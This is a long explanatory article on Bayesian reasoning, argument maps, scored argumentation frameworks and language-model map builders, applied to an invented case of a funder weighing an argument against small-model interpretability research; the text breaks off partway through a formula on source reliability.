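# How far one argument should change research priorities: argument maps, Bayesian networks, cruxes and expert elicitation

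## What it means for an argument to change a research priority

Research prioritisation means dividing money and labour among competing lines of research. Government agencies, foundations, laboratories and individual scientists all do this, and they base much of it on arguments rather than data, such as a memo, conversation or blog post giving reasons why some line of work will or will not produce useful results. Several fields offer methods for deciding how much weight such an argument deserves. Argument maps are diagrams of which statements support which. Bayesian networks add probabilities to a diagram of connected claims. Another method is to look for cruxes, the claims that a disagreement depends on. Expert elicitation collects probabilities from a panel of experts by a fixed procedure. All of these methods assume some idea of what a correct response to an argument would be, and probability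 theory provides only part of that idea.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A funder pays for interpretability research on small AI models. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network, and small models are cheap to run and easier to take apart. The funder has little interest in small models for their own sake. The money makes sense mainly if the methods will also work on frontier models, the largest and most capable systems of the day. So a good deal hangs on one claim:

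- **H:** the methods found on small models will carry over to frontier models.

The funder gives H a probability of 40%. Then a critic sends in an argument:

- **P1:** frontier models represent concepts differently from small models.
- **P2:** the methods depend on the small models' way of representing concepts.
- So the methods will not carry over.

The critic reports no new experiment. In this example, interpretability on small models is the *research direction*, a line of work that could receive more or less money and labour. H is the *target claim*, whose probability the argument is meant to change and on which the direction's value depends.

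A funder who finds the critic persuasive might say "we should stop paying for this", which combines three judgments: the probability of H, the value of the direction (how much good the funder expects from further grants), and how the direction ranks against everything else the money could buy. An argument can affect these differently. If small-model projects also train people who go on to do other useful work, the direction keeps some value even when H looks very unlikely. A different critic might show that frontier laboratories will find the same methods on their own, which would leave the probability of H at 40% but make the grants less valuable.

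A research direction's rank also depends on the value of the alternatives. A direction far ahead of the others can lose a lot of value and still rank first, while one in a near tie can drop a place after a tiny change. If the funder's second choice also relies on small models resembling large ones, P1 lowers the value of both and may not change their order. Most of the theory concerns only the probability.

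### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability a person gives a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account is the *prior*, and the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. The arithmetic is easiest in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes 20/80, or 1 to 4. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then

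posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a laboratory gives a new battery material a 20% chance of surviving a thousand charging cycles. Materials that would survive pass a short test 60% of the time, and materials that would fail pass it 15% of the time. The new material passes. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the odds of survival rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the probability is now 50%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the probability at 20%.

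The critic's argument may be partly an observation, as passing a test is. P1 is a claim about real systems that somebody could check, and a well-informed person's belief in it is itself some evidence. The step from P1 and P2 to the conclusion is harder to count as an observation, because the funder could have reasoned it through without the critic or any new data.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss nobody saw, someone has to look at the coin, because thinking won't help. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical, and thinking removes it. Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty, as does the critic's letter.

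### Why an ideal reasoner would learn nothing

Bayes' rule rests on a general theory of how confident people ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms of this theory. The first is that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, so a person's confidence in a claim and in its negation must add up to 100%. The second, *conditionalization*, is that a person who receives evidence must drop every possibility it rules out and scale up their confidence in the rest in proportion.

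A common defence of the laws of probability uses bets. Someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so a person who buys both spends $105 to get back $100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

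The same standard becomes very demanding when extended to logic. A logical truth holds however the world turns out, so anyone less than certain of it will accept a bet against it at some odds and be sure to lose. The laws of probability also forbid being more confident in a claim than in anything the claim entails. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. This requirement is called *logical omniscience*. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners.

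Like someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit of π, the funder may not have worked out what follows from what they already believe. If P1 and P2 together strictly ruled out H, an ideal Bayesian who gave H a probability of 40% could give at most 60% to both premises being true. Such a reasoner would have made these probabilities consistent before the critic wrote, and so would learn nothing from the letter. A real funder may well have believed both premises fairly firmly, and given H 40%, without ever considering them together.

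### The problem of old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour showed that this idealisation causes problems for ordinary science too. By 1915 astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, advances at a rate they could not explain. Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity that year by showing that it accounted for the anomaly. But the advance was already certain, so it had probability 1 whether the theory was true or false. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and by this reasoning the anomaly should not have raised Einstein's confidence in his theory, though almost everyone thinks he was right to become more confident.

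Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it entailed the old fact. A person who is not logically omniscient can learn such an entailment.

Garber also describes a case in which old evidence rightly adds no credibility. A scientist builds a hypothesis specifically to fit a known fact, so its initial probability already takes the fit into account. This case should concern funders. If the 40% already includes a discount for the possibility that big models work differently inside, the critic's argument may be good, but it repeats a point the estimate already reflects, and lowering the estimate again would count that point twice.

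### Settling for coherence in the end

Garber considers one way for someone who learns from an argument to revise their probabilities. On finding that hypothesis *h* entails evidence *e*, the person sets the probability of *e* given *h* to 1 and then adjusts their other beliefs until they are coherent again. Garber rejects this because the adjustment can raise the probability of *h*, lower it or leave it unchanged. The method also fails in the Mercury case, because the evidence is already certain and there is nothing to adjust. Coherence wouldn't tell the funder which beliefs to revise either. On noticing that the premises clash with H, the funder could restore coherence by giving up some of H or some of the premises.

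Garrabrant and colleagues later formalized the idea of eventual coherence. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Their criterion is, roughly, that no trader can make unlimited profits at those prices using an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses. They prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Its probabilities become coherent in the limit, and it learns patterns long before it can prove them. For example, its probability for "this digit is a 7" settles near 10% when it has no quick way to compute the digit.

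Garrabrant and colleagues' account of uncertainty about logic is principled, but it is no use for deciding a grant. They call it "ultimately impractical" because the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It also works on sentences in a formal language, and nobody has translated the claim "frontier models represent concepts differently" into one.

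### Treating the logical step as something to learn

Garber's preferred answer keeps conditionalization but applies it only to the sentences that matter to the question at hand, rather than modelling a reasoner who considers everything in one ideal language. One of these sentences can be "*h* entails *e*", treated as a single unanalysed item that might be true or false, with the condition that anyone who accepts both *h* and the entailment must accept *e*. Garber proves that a person can then be uncertain about the entailment without incoherence, and that learning it can raise the probability of *h* even when *e* was already certain.

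His numerical illustration starts with *h* at 40%, the entailment at 40% and *e* at 100%:

| | Entailment holds | Entailment does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| *h* true | 30% | 10% |
| *h* false | 10% | 50% |

When the person learns that the entailment holds, they discard the right-hand column. That leaves 30 parts for *h* and 10 against, so the probability of *h* rises to 75%. The discovery had a probability of 30/40 if *h* was true and 10/60 if it was false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5.

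The funder could do the same with "P1 and P2 together rule out H". But the 75% came from the 30% in the top left cell, which Garber chose. His construction allows any value there from just above 16% to 40%, which puts the posterior anywhere from just above 40% to 100%. Other equally coherent tables would make *h* less probable. The method allows a logical discovery to change a belief, but how much and in which direction depends entirely on the person's own judgements.

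Ellery Eells also objected in 1985 that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of enormously complicated logical truths, since even a small list of sentences generates them. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, add that people fall short of omniscience because their time and mental effort are limited, and that a smaller vocabulary does not capture those limits. Bas van Fraassen argued that being unsure of an entailment contradicts the probability laws that Garber wants to keep.

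Other philosophers extended Garber's approach to cases where a theory explains old evidence without strictly entailing it. These extensions matter here because the critic's conclusion does not strictly follow. Methods that depend on one kind of representation might still adapt to another. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the extensions are "either unsound or under-motivated". Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects all Garber-style solutions and holds that a classical Bayesian solution was available all along.

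John Earman's objection applies most directly to funders. A physics student hears in her first lecture on general relativity that the theory explains Mercury's orbit, and she rightly becomes less confident in Newton's theory. But she couldn't have updated from an earlier, lower probability that the theory explains the orbit, because she had never heard of general relativity. Many funders are in the same position when they first hear an argument. Someone who had never considered that large models might represent concepts differently has no prior for the critic's reasoning.

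The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, which is to add new possibilities while keeping the proportions among the old ones. If the probabilities of two theories were in the ratio 1 to 2 and a third is added, the ratio becomes 1 to 2 to *x*, where the rule does not determine *x*. The first theory's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + *x*), which accounts for the student's drop in confidence.

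### Ruling out possibilities by thinking

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed counting as possible whatever a person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every possible case, so under this looser definition of possibility, being unsure of a hard theorem is no longer irrational. Skipper and Bjerring object that the definition is too loose, because a reasoner could miss the most obvious consequence of a belief and still count as rational. They find the same dilemma in Jaakko Hintikka's proposal to admit logically impossible worlds. If those worlds must obey some weaker logic, the reasoner has to be omniscient in that logic, and if they don't have to obey any, the reasoner needs no logical competence.

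Hacking's account dealt mainly with what a person may believe at one moment. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) extends it to changes of belief. When a person learns something, whether by looking or by thinking, they rule out some possibilities and rescale the probabilities of those that remain.

One of his worked cases has the same structure as the critic's argument. A reasoner gives claim A a probability of 1/4, claim B 2/3, and "A or B" 3/4, which implies a probability of 1/6 that both are true. The reasoner then works out that A and B are not both true, removes that 1/6, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A falls from 1/4 to 1/10, and B from 2/3 to 3/5. If H takes the place of A, and the two premises together take the place of B, the lesson is that a good argument against H should usually also lower the probability that both premises are true.

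The size of the fall depended on the overlap of 1/6. Had the reasoner held no view on "A or B", any overlap from 0 to 1/4 would have been consistent with the other figures, and the probability of A could have ended anywhere between 0 and 1/4. The funder can likewise ask how much of the 40% came from scenarios in which both premises are true and the methods carry over anyway. If hardly any did, the argument should hardly change the probability of H. A strong but inconclusive argument will make those scenarios less probable without ruling them out. Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditionalization covers such changes, in which a claim becomes more probable without becoming certain.

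Pettigrew also answers the complaint that Hacking excuses lazy reasoning, using a theorem of Good's. If free information might change a decision, a person should expect to decide better by taking it. If getting the information takes time, effort or money, it is worth getting when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs them. Thinking takes time and effort, so people deserve criticism for failing to think something through only when doing so would have been worth it. Pettigrew leaves open how people actually get from premises to a conclusion and how a theory should represent that, but the test can be used without settling either question. For example, a funder may have good reason to spend a week on the critic's letter if a renewal decision is due next month, but has little reason to if it has just committed its whole budget for three years.

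## Writing the argument out as a map

If the funder decides the critic's letter deserves some time, the first step is to establish exactly what it argues. A persuasive letter can leave out the one premise its reader would have rejected. An argument map puts each statement in its own box and uses lines to show which statements the author offers as reasons for or against others. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, but it only became popular once people could draw the maps with software.

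### From a letter to a map

The mapper first rewords the conclusion as a claim that somebody could check. "The methods will not carry over" is too vague, because it could mean that no method will work on any frontier model or only that most will need heavy repair. The funder might settle on "within three years, no team will use a method from these projects to predict correctly how a frontier model behaves". The 40% for H then has to refer to that claim. If the funder chose that number with a different claim in mind, the funder needs to reconsider it.

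An argument map should have only one claim at the top. Johansson (2024) argues in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* that this claim should not also serve as a reason for something else in the map, because the map would then mix two arguments. So "the funder should stop paying" needs a separate map, where the failure of the methods is one premise among others about costs and alternatives.

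Next the mapper removes rhetoric and repetition and gives each remaining premise its own box. The chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* explains that each premise gets a separate box because each needs its own justification. The premises in the critic's letter are P1 (frontier models represent concepts differently from the small models) and P2 (the methods depend on how the small models represent concepts).

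Could someone accept both premises and still reject the conclusion? Yes, by supposing that researchers will adapt the methods. The critic must therefore be assuming something like this:

- **P3 (unstated):** researchers will not manage to adapt the methods to the frontier models' way of representing concepts.

Some premises support a conclusion only in combination. To find them, the mapper supposes that one premise is false and asks whether the others still give any reason to believe the conclusion. If frontier models represent concepts just as small ones do, it hardly matters how much the methods depend on that representation, so P1 and P2 belong to a single reason, as does P3. If the critic had added that the methods would take too long to run on a frontier model, that would be an independent reason, which could hold even if P1 were refuted. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach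 Reasoning* points out that readers can see this difference at once on a map but often miss it in prose.

Last come objections and replies, each attached to the particular premise it concerns. With one invented objection and reply, the map looks like this:

- **Contention:** the methods will not carry over to frontier models.
  - **Reason 1** (needs all three premises)
    - P1: frontier models represent concepts differently from small models.
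    - P2: the methods depend on the small models' way of representing concepts.
    - [P3: researchers will not manage to adapt the methods.]
      - *Objection:* researchers could repeat the whole procedure on a frontier model and learn its representations from scratch.
        - *Reply:* that would cost too much at frontier scale.

The critic's case depends as much on P3, which the letter never mentions, as on P1, which the funder may have spent an hour thinking about. But P3 is the mapper's guess. The critic might instead have assumed that the difference in P1 is too large for any method to bridge. Researchers would test that assumption by comparing the models' representations, but they would test P3 by trying to adapt a method. The easiest way to find out which premise the critic meant is to ask.

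A map can be useful even if it never settles the dispute. The forum post *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"* argues that the people in a debate may have staked their reputations on their views, while a grant-maker or other neutral decision-maker is still undecided. A map can help that decision-maker quickly check whether one side ever answered the other's objection.

### The aluminium tubes

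In 2002 much of the US intelligence community believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Part of the case was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that suited centrifuges for enriching uranium but not conventional rockets. Lengbeyer (2014) maps this argument step by step in *Critical Thinking in the Intelligence Community*.

Lengbeyer's first version has a single premise, that Iraq is seeking the tubes, below the contention that it has restarted the programme. The inference needs a second premise, that Iraq will use the tubes for nuclear weapons. The analysts' remarks about the tubes' properties support that unstated premise, since those properties have no bearing on whether Iraq is trying to buy the tubes. But even if the tubes are suitable for centrifuges, it doesn't follow that Iraq will build centrifuges. Lengbeyer therefore adds three more premises: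 that the tubes are unsuitable for rockets, that Iraq has no other use for them in mind, and that Iraq won't use them for something they don't suit. He notes that other sets of premises would complete the inference equally well, so one text can have several reasonable maps.

The analysts gave two reasons for thinking that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. The first was the alloy, but the commission that investigated the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that numerous countries, including Iraq, had made rockets from it. The second was that the manufacturing tolerances were tighter than a rocket needs, which assumes that Iraq would not ask for more precision than necessary. The commission learned that Iraq had reverse-engineered an Italian rocket, and someone copying a design may well copy its tolerances too. With both reasons in doubt, Lengbeyer can trace the doubt up the map from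 the rocket premise to the claim about centrifuges, and then to the contention.

Lengbeyer drew the map with hindsight, and its most damaging objections came from the commission's investigators. Mapping could have shown an analyst in 2002 that a great deal depended on whether anyone made rockets from this alloy, but someone would still have had to find out. The map also doesn't show that the contention was false, because the tubes were only a small part of the evidence, as Lengbeyer acknowledges. The CIA's 2009 manual told analysts to articulate all their premises, stated and unstated, but gave no practical advice on finding the unstated ones. Lengbeyer adds a procedure for finding them.

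Philosophers often write arguments in "standard form", a numbered list of premises and the inferences drawn from them, which contains essentially the same text as a map. Lengbeyer expects maps to work better but admits that nobody had compared the two as ways of working through an argument. The nearest evidence he cites is a 2014 undergraduate thesis, which found that philosophy students understood arguments better from ready-made maps than from standard-form lists or prose.

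### Three notations

Lengbeyer drew his map in Rationale, a program associated with the philosopher Tim van Gelder. It is one of several ways to lay out an argument, and an older one comes from Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin sorts the parts of an argument by function:

| Part | Function | In the critic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the author wants the reader to accept | The methods will not carry over |
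| Data | The facts offered for it | P1 |
| Warrant | The rule that leads from data to claim | A method built for one kind of representation fails on another |
| Backing | Grounds for trusting the rule | None given |
| Qualifier | How strongly the claim follows | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal | Conditions under which it fails | Unless researchers adapt the methods |

Toulmin's scheme suits arguments that fall short of proof, because it has a place for "probably" and for exceptions. It also makes it clear that the critic's letter lacks backing, which is a weakness. The scheme becomes clumsy with longer arguments, where the warrant of one step is often the claim of another and needs data and a warrant of its own.

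Rationale's box-and-line maps avoid this by using only a few kinds of element. Each statement is a premise or a conclusion, and any premise can become the conclusion of further reasoning below it. A green area groups the premises that form one reason, and a red area marks an objection. The maps can grow to any depth and show which parts of an argument fail if a premise is false. But they have no standard way to mark a claim as probable, so a weak reason and a strong one can look the same.

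Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel designed their issue-based information systems around 1970 for planning problems, in which people may disagree about what the question is. Their maps start with an issue phrased as a question, then add positions that answer it and arguments for or against those positions. The funder's issue might be "what should we do with next year's interpretability budget?", with positions such as "renew the small-model grants" and "pay for access to frontier models". Such maps are good for recording a meeting and keeping track of the alternatives. But the critic's whole letter would probably appear as one argument against the first position, and P3 would stay hidden.

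The box-and-line map is the best of the three for a single letter, because the funder needs to break one inference into its parts. The issue-based map is more useful later, when the funder compares grants.

### Johansson's criticism of the manuals

Intelligence agencies teach mapping as a *structured analytic technique*, their term for any step-by-step method meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit. Johansson finds their literature confused about what a map is for. One widely used manual, by Randolph Pherson and Richards Heuer, gives eight steps for mapping, with green lines for support, red for objections and orange for rebuttals. Johansson calls the colour coding convoluted and warns that it may give a false sense of security. The manual also treats an objection without an orange line as a sign of a flaw, but she finds it unclear whether the flaw is in one box or in the whole argument.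 The last step is to dismiss an argument if its reason can be rebutted, which would be wrong for any argument with a second, independent reason.

She also objects to putting several rival hypotheses in one map. She advises comparing them first, using Bayesian methods or Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts use a table to score how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, and then mapping a single main claim. This makes the diagram cleaner, but the analyst is then mapping a claim they have already chosen, and may become more confident without learning anything new. Pherson and Heuer recommend the same order and count the extra confidence as a benefit.

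Johansson's last criticism is that putting a number on every box would mislead, because the boxes contain a mix of established facts, value judgements and tentative judgements such as "the item was probably stolen", and not all of these are matters of probability. She is right about value judgements such as "Training young researchers is worth paying for", which have no probability in the ordinary sense. But she also includes matters of fact among the unsuitable boxes, and a probability is useful for P1 because it is a matter of fact about which the funder is unsure. She suggests asking whether each belief is justified instead of using numbers, but she leaves the question of when a belief counts as justified to future research, so the funder has no guidance on how far to move from 40%.

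### What students gain from mapping

Most of the evidence on mapping comes from university courses. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), van Gelder pools 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course with mapping exercises. He measures the gain as an effect size, which is the average improvement divided by the spread of scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

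| | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Courses with argument mapping (26 studies) | about 0.7 |
| Those in which mapping was the main activity (15 studies) | 0.85 |
| Other critical-thinking teaching at college level | 0.34 |
| One semester at college, with no special course | about 0.11 |

The bottom two rows come from other researchers' meta-analyses, so the table compares different students taking different tests. Better teachers or keener students could explain part of the gap. Students who try harder on the second test will also appear to have learned more. One Melbourne project dealt with this by counting each student's better score towards the course mark. At the time of the review, nobody had run a large randomised trial, and van Gelder has an obvious interest in the result.

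Other reviews report less striking results. Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023), a service at the Technical University of Munich, summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer of computer programs for collaborative learning through argument, a broader category than mapping. Across 1,235 school and university students, the programs had an effect size of 0.39 on argumentation skills and no effect on subject knowledge.

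The newest review is *Meta-Analysis of Argument Visualization Tools in Higher Education*, published in 2026 by Michael Pin-Chuan Lin and three colleagues. Fairleigh Dickinson University (FDU, 2026), where one of the four teaches, reports that it covers 14 studies and finds significant gains in critical thinking and academic writing, largest among multilingual students and those learning English as a foreign language. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it can't be used to check van Gelder's 0.7. According to the announcement, students improved most when the tools came with focused, guided instruction, and less when teachers used them throughout a course, whereas van Gelder found larger gains with more mapping. These findings may be compatible if guidance and feedback matter more than hours spent mapping, since van Gelder's most intensive courses also had the most skilled instructors.

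A gain on a critical-thinking test shows that students got better at the kind of problem in the test, such as spotting an assumption in a short passage. Because the test contains no maps, the gain is some evidence that practice with maps builds a general skill. It doesn't show that people become better at judging probabilities, or that an untrained person who draws one map will reach a better decision. The funder's position is closer to that of the untrained person. Van Gelder notes that one well-known test has separate scales for verbal reasoning, argument analysis, hypothesis testing, likelihood and uncertainty, and decision-making. He expects mapping to help more with some of these than others, probably verbal reasoning and argument analysis, but the funder's problem depends heavily on likelihood. Researchers have also tested maps on intelligence problems, which is more direct evidence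 about their use at work.

### Scores on the boxes

Some systems also calculate how strong each claim is, given everything connected to it. *Argument Mapper* (2017), a tool for intelligence analysts, does this automatically. Computer scientists have a family of formal versions called quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks. The user gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments are considered, and marks which arguments attack or support which others. A formula then updates the scores across the map, so that supporting arguments raise an argument's score and attacking arguments lower it.

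*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three arguments. The first, that a carbon tax reduces emissions, has a base score of 0.7. The second, that the tax raises costs for households and firms, attacks the first and has a score of 0.6. The third, that the revenue can go into renewable energy, supports the first and has a score of 0.8. The paper's formula, Quadratic Energy, has three steps.

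1. Subtract the attackers' total from the supporters' total: *a* = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
2. Turn the difference into a number between 0 and 1: *E* = *a*² / (1 + *a*²) = 0.04 / 1.04 ≈ 0.038.
3. Because *a* is positive, move the base score that fraction of the way towards 1: 0.7 + 0.038 × 0.3 ≈ 0.712.

If *a* had been negative, the score would have moved the same fraction of the way towards 0.

The result looks like a 71% probability, and it isn't one. To begin with, the formula is only one of several. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, describe a program that lets users choose among three. With the carbon tax numbers they give these scores:

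| | Quadratic Energy | Euler-based | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and supporter | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Attacker only | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the claim ends up well above or well below one half depending on which formula the user chooses. Facts about carbon taxes can't settle which formula is right, because the formulas reflect different views of how arguments should combine.

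Repeating an argument also distorts the score. If somebody enters the renewable energy argument a second time in other words, *a* rises to 1.0 and the Quadratic Energy score increases from 0.71 to 0.85, because the formula counts the same point twice.

The most serious problem is that the formula has no likelihood ratio, so it can't account for whether an argument is evidence about the claim at all. Even if a carbon tax certainly raises costs, that is no evidence that it fails to cut emissions, because higher costs are part of how the tax is supposed to work. Higher costs are an objection to adopting the tax, which is a different claim, but the formula counts them as lowering the chance that emissions fall. In the funder's map, an argument that small-model research is overpriced could lower the score of H in the same way.

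Scores like these can still help identify the claims in a large debate that face unanswered attacks, but the funder should not use a score as the new probability of H.

### Language models as map builders

Mapping a long text by hand takes practice and time, but language models can now draft a map in moments. The best evidence on how faithful such drafts are comes from *Why They Disagree* (2025), which studies arguments about AI risk on a long-running interview podcast. Several language models working together summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and impacts, then extracted conclusions and premises and marked each premise as explicit or implicit. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning. They found no invented content, and neither reviewer had reservations about 196 of the chains. Models can evidently extract arguments without making things up, but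 it is harder to check whether they pick the right implicit premises, because a text usually allows several.

Other systems have the model supply the arguments itself. In Dejl and colleagues' program, a user enters a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and the model writes arguments for and against it. The program prompts the model for a confidence level for each argument, then uses these as base scores to calculate a result. Users can change the scores or add arguments. The program gives every claim equal numbers of supporters and attackers, so neither side is missing, but a lopsided question can look evenly balanced unless the scores make up for it.

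Alfano and colleagues refine the base scores using the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced while extracting the arguments. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its extraction. They are a poor guide to an argument's strength, because a model can have high confidence that a speaker made an argument even when the argument is bad.

Models also disagree about argument strength when they judge a debate as a whole. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six models rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. Agreement averaged only 0.31 to 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then asked each model how strongly one argument attacks another, for every pair, and combined the answers with a fixed formula. Agreement rose to about 0.62. Telling the models what kind of strength to look for did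 not have this effect, and in one of the two types of debate it cut agreement to 0.06.

That is a good reason to ask a model about one link at a time. But six models can agree and all be wrong, and Misra and colleagues say that their score measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, not whether it is true. The score also did not track how convincing people found the arguments.

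*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete of these systems, a chat program that attaches a map to a model's own answers. The program can use Toulmin's scheme, formal logic, Bayesian maps or the scored maps described above. A panel of other models checks each draft and sends it back for repair if most of them reject it. In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper that month, and the map puts the case for accepting at 40%. The researcher raises the score for having enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, and the figure rises to 52%. The model then accepts the edit and drops a related objection, and the figure rises to 63%. The researcher was correcting a mistaken assumption, but someone who just wanted to say yes could have raised the figure the same way.

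Nowak and colleagues also tested whether models answer less accurately when they draw maps than when they use ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Across three benchmarks and two models, they found no consistent loss of accuracy. Bayesian maps raised one model's score on a set of very hard questions from 25.6% to 28.6%, while scored maps lowered the other model's score from 84.6% to 79.5% on questions that need several steps of inference. The researchers have not yet tested whether the maps help people notice errors. They also caution that a map shows the reasoning a model states, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

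That last problem matters less for the critic's letter, because the reasoning is the critic's own and the funder can ask about it. The funder could have a model draft the map and suggest several candidates for the hidden premise, then send the draft to the critic and ask which premise they intended.

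## Putting a number on a single argument

The map shows the funder what the critic's case depends on, but the probability it gives H is still 40%. The funder can use the letter to reach a new figure in two ways. In the *premise route*, the funder estimates how likely the premises are and works out what that means for H. In the *evidence route*, the funder treats the letter like a test result and asks how often a critic would come up with an argument this good if H were true, and how often if H were false.

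### Working through the premises

The premise route takes four judgements, with invented numbers as before:

- P1 (frontier models represent concepts differently) has a probability of 60%.
- If P1 is true, P2 (the methods depend on the small models' way of representing concepts) has a probability of 50%.
- If both are true, H has a probability of 10%.
- If at least one is false, H has a probability of 45%.

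Both premises are true with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so

probability of H = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.345.

The argument has lowered the probability of H from 40% to 34.5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.79 would have had the same effect.

The 10% accounts for P3, the unstated premise that researchers will not manage to adapt the methods. If P1 and P2 are true, the methods can carry over only if somebody adapts them, and the funder gives that a one in ten chance. The 45% is slightly above the original 40% because one threat to H is gone. The increase is small because the methods could still fail for other reasons, such as the cost of running them on a very large model.

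The result depends heavily on the 45%, the easily forgotten probability of H if the premises are not both true. A funder who put it at 60% would end up with H at 45%, so a letter attacking H would have raised its probability from 40%. That would be a sign that the numbers are inconsistent. The original 40% already implied a probability for the premises. If H is 10% likely when both are true and 45% likely otherwise, H can be 40% likely overall only if the chance that both are true is one in seven, or about 14%. Perhaps the letter persuaded the funder to raise that chance to 30%. Or perhaps the funder had believed 30% all along and never noticed that it conflicted with the 40% for H, in which case either number could be changed.

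### Treating the letter as evidence

For the evidence route, the funder needs to judge how often a capable critic who went looking would find an argument this good if H is true, and how often if H is false. Suppose the answers are 60% and 80%. Among 100 claims like H, of which 40 are true, critics would find such an argument against 24 of the true claims and 48 of the false ones. Of these 72 claims, 24 are true, so the probability of H falls from 40% to 33.3%.

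The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Only the ratio matters, so 30% and 40% would have given the same answer. The figure for a true claim is as high as 60% because clever people can usually find something plausible to say against one. The funder could check both figures against old grants by counting what share of projects faced an objection this good at the time, separately for those whose methods carried over and those whose methods didn't. Whoever judges the old objections should not know how the projects turned out, because knowing that a project failed makes the objections to it seem better than they were.

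### Choosing a route

The premise route is better when the funder can judge the premises independently, perhaps because its own staff have worked on frontier models. It also shows what to check next. Raising P1 from 60% to 80%, for example, would bring H down to 31%. The evidence route is better when the premises are too technical for the funder to judge, when the argument is too tangled to split up, or when a lot depends on who wrote the letter and why.

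A perfectly consistent funder would get the same answer either way, since both routes estimate the probability of H given the letter. Here they differ by 1.2 percentage points, much less than the likely error in any of the inputs. A large gap means some of the judgements conflict. Suppose the funder can find no fault with the premises and gives them a joint probability of 90%. The premise route then puts H at 13.5%, while the evidence route still gives 33.3%. The funder should ask where the 90% came from. If it rests on independent knowledge of frontier models, the evidence route has left that knowledge out and 13.5% is the better estimate. If it rests only on the letter, the funder has probably been too impressed by a well-written case, because critics write equally convincing letters about methods that turn out to work.

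Multiplying the two likelihood ratios together would be a mistake. It would bring H down to 28% by counting the same letter twice.

### What makes an argument strong

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, built a theory of argument strength on Bayes' rule and applied it to the fallacies listed in textbooks. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a standard example of a bad argument. But "this drug is safe, because fifty studies found no side effects" has the same form and is fairly convincing. On the Bayesian account, they differ in their likelihood ratios. Fifty studies would probably have found side effects if there were any, whereas nobody would have proved that ghosts don't exist, whether or not they do. So arguments with the same form can differ in strength because of their content.

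Textbooks also tend to treat attacks on the arguer and appeals to authority as fallacies. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes a newer view, that facts about the source are often legitimate evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to include them in the likelihood ratio. The probability of hearing a report, if the claim is true, is an average of two cases:

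P(report if true) = P(report if true and source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report if true and source unreliable) × P(unreliable).

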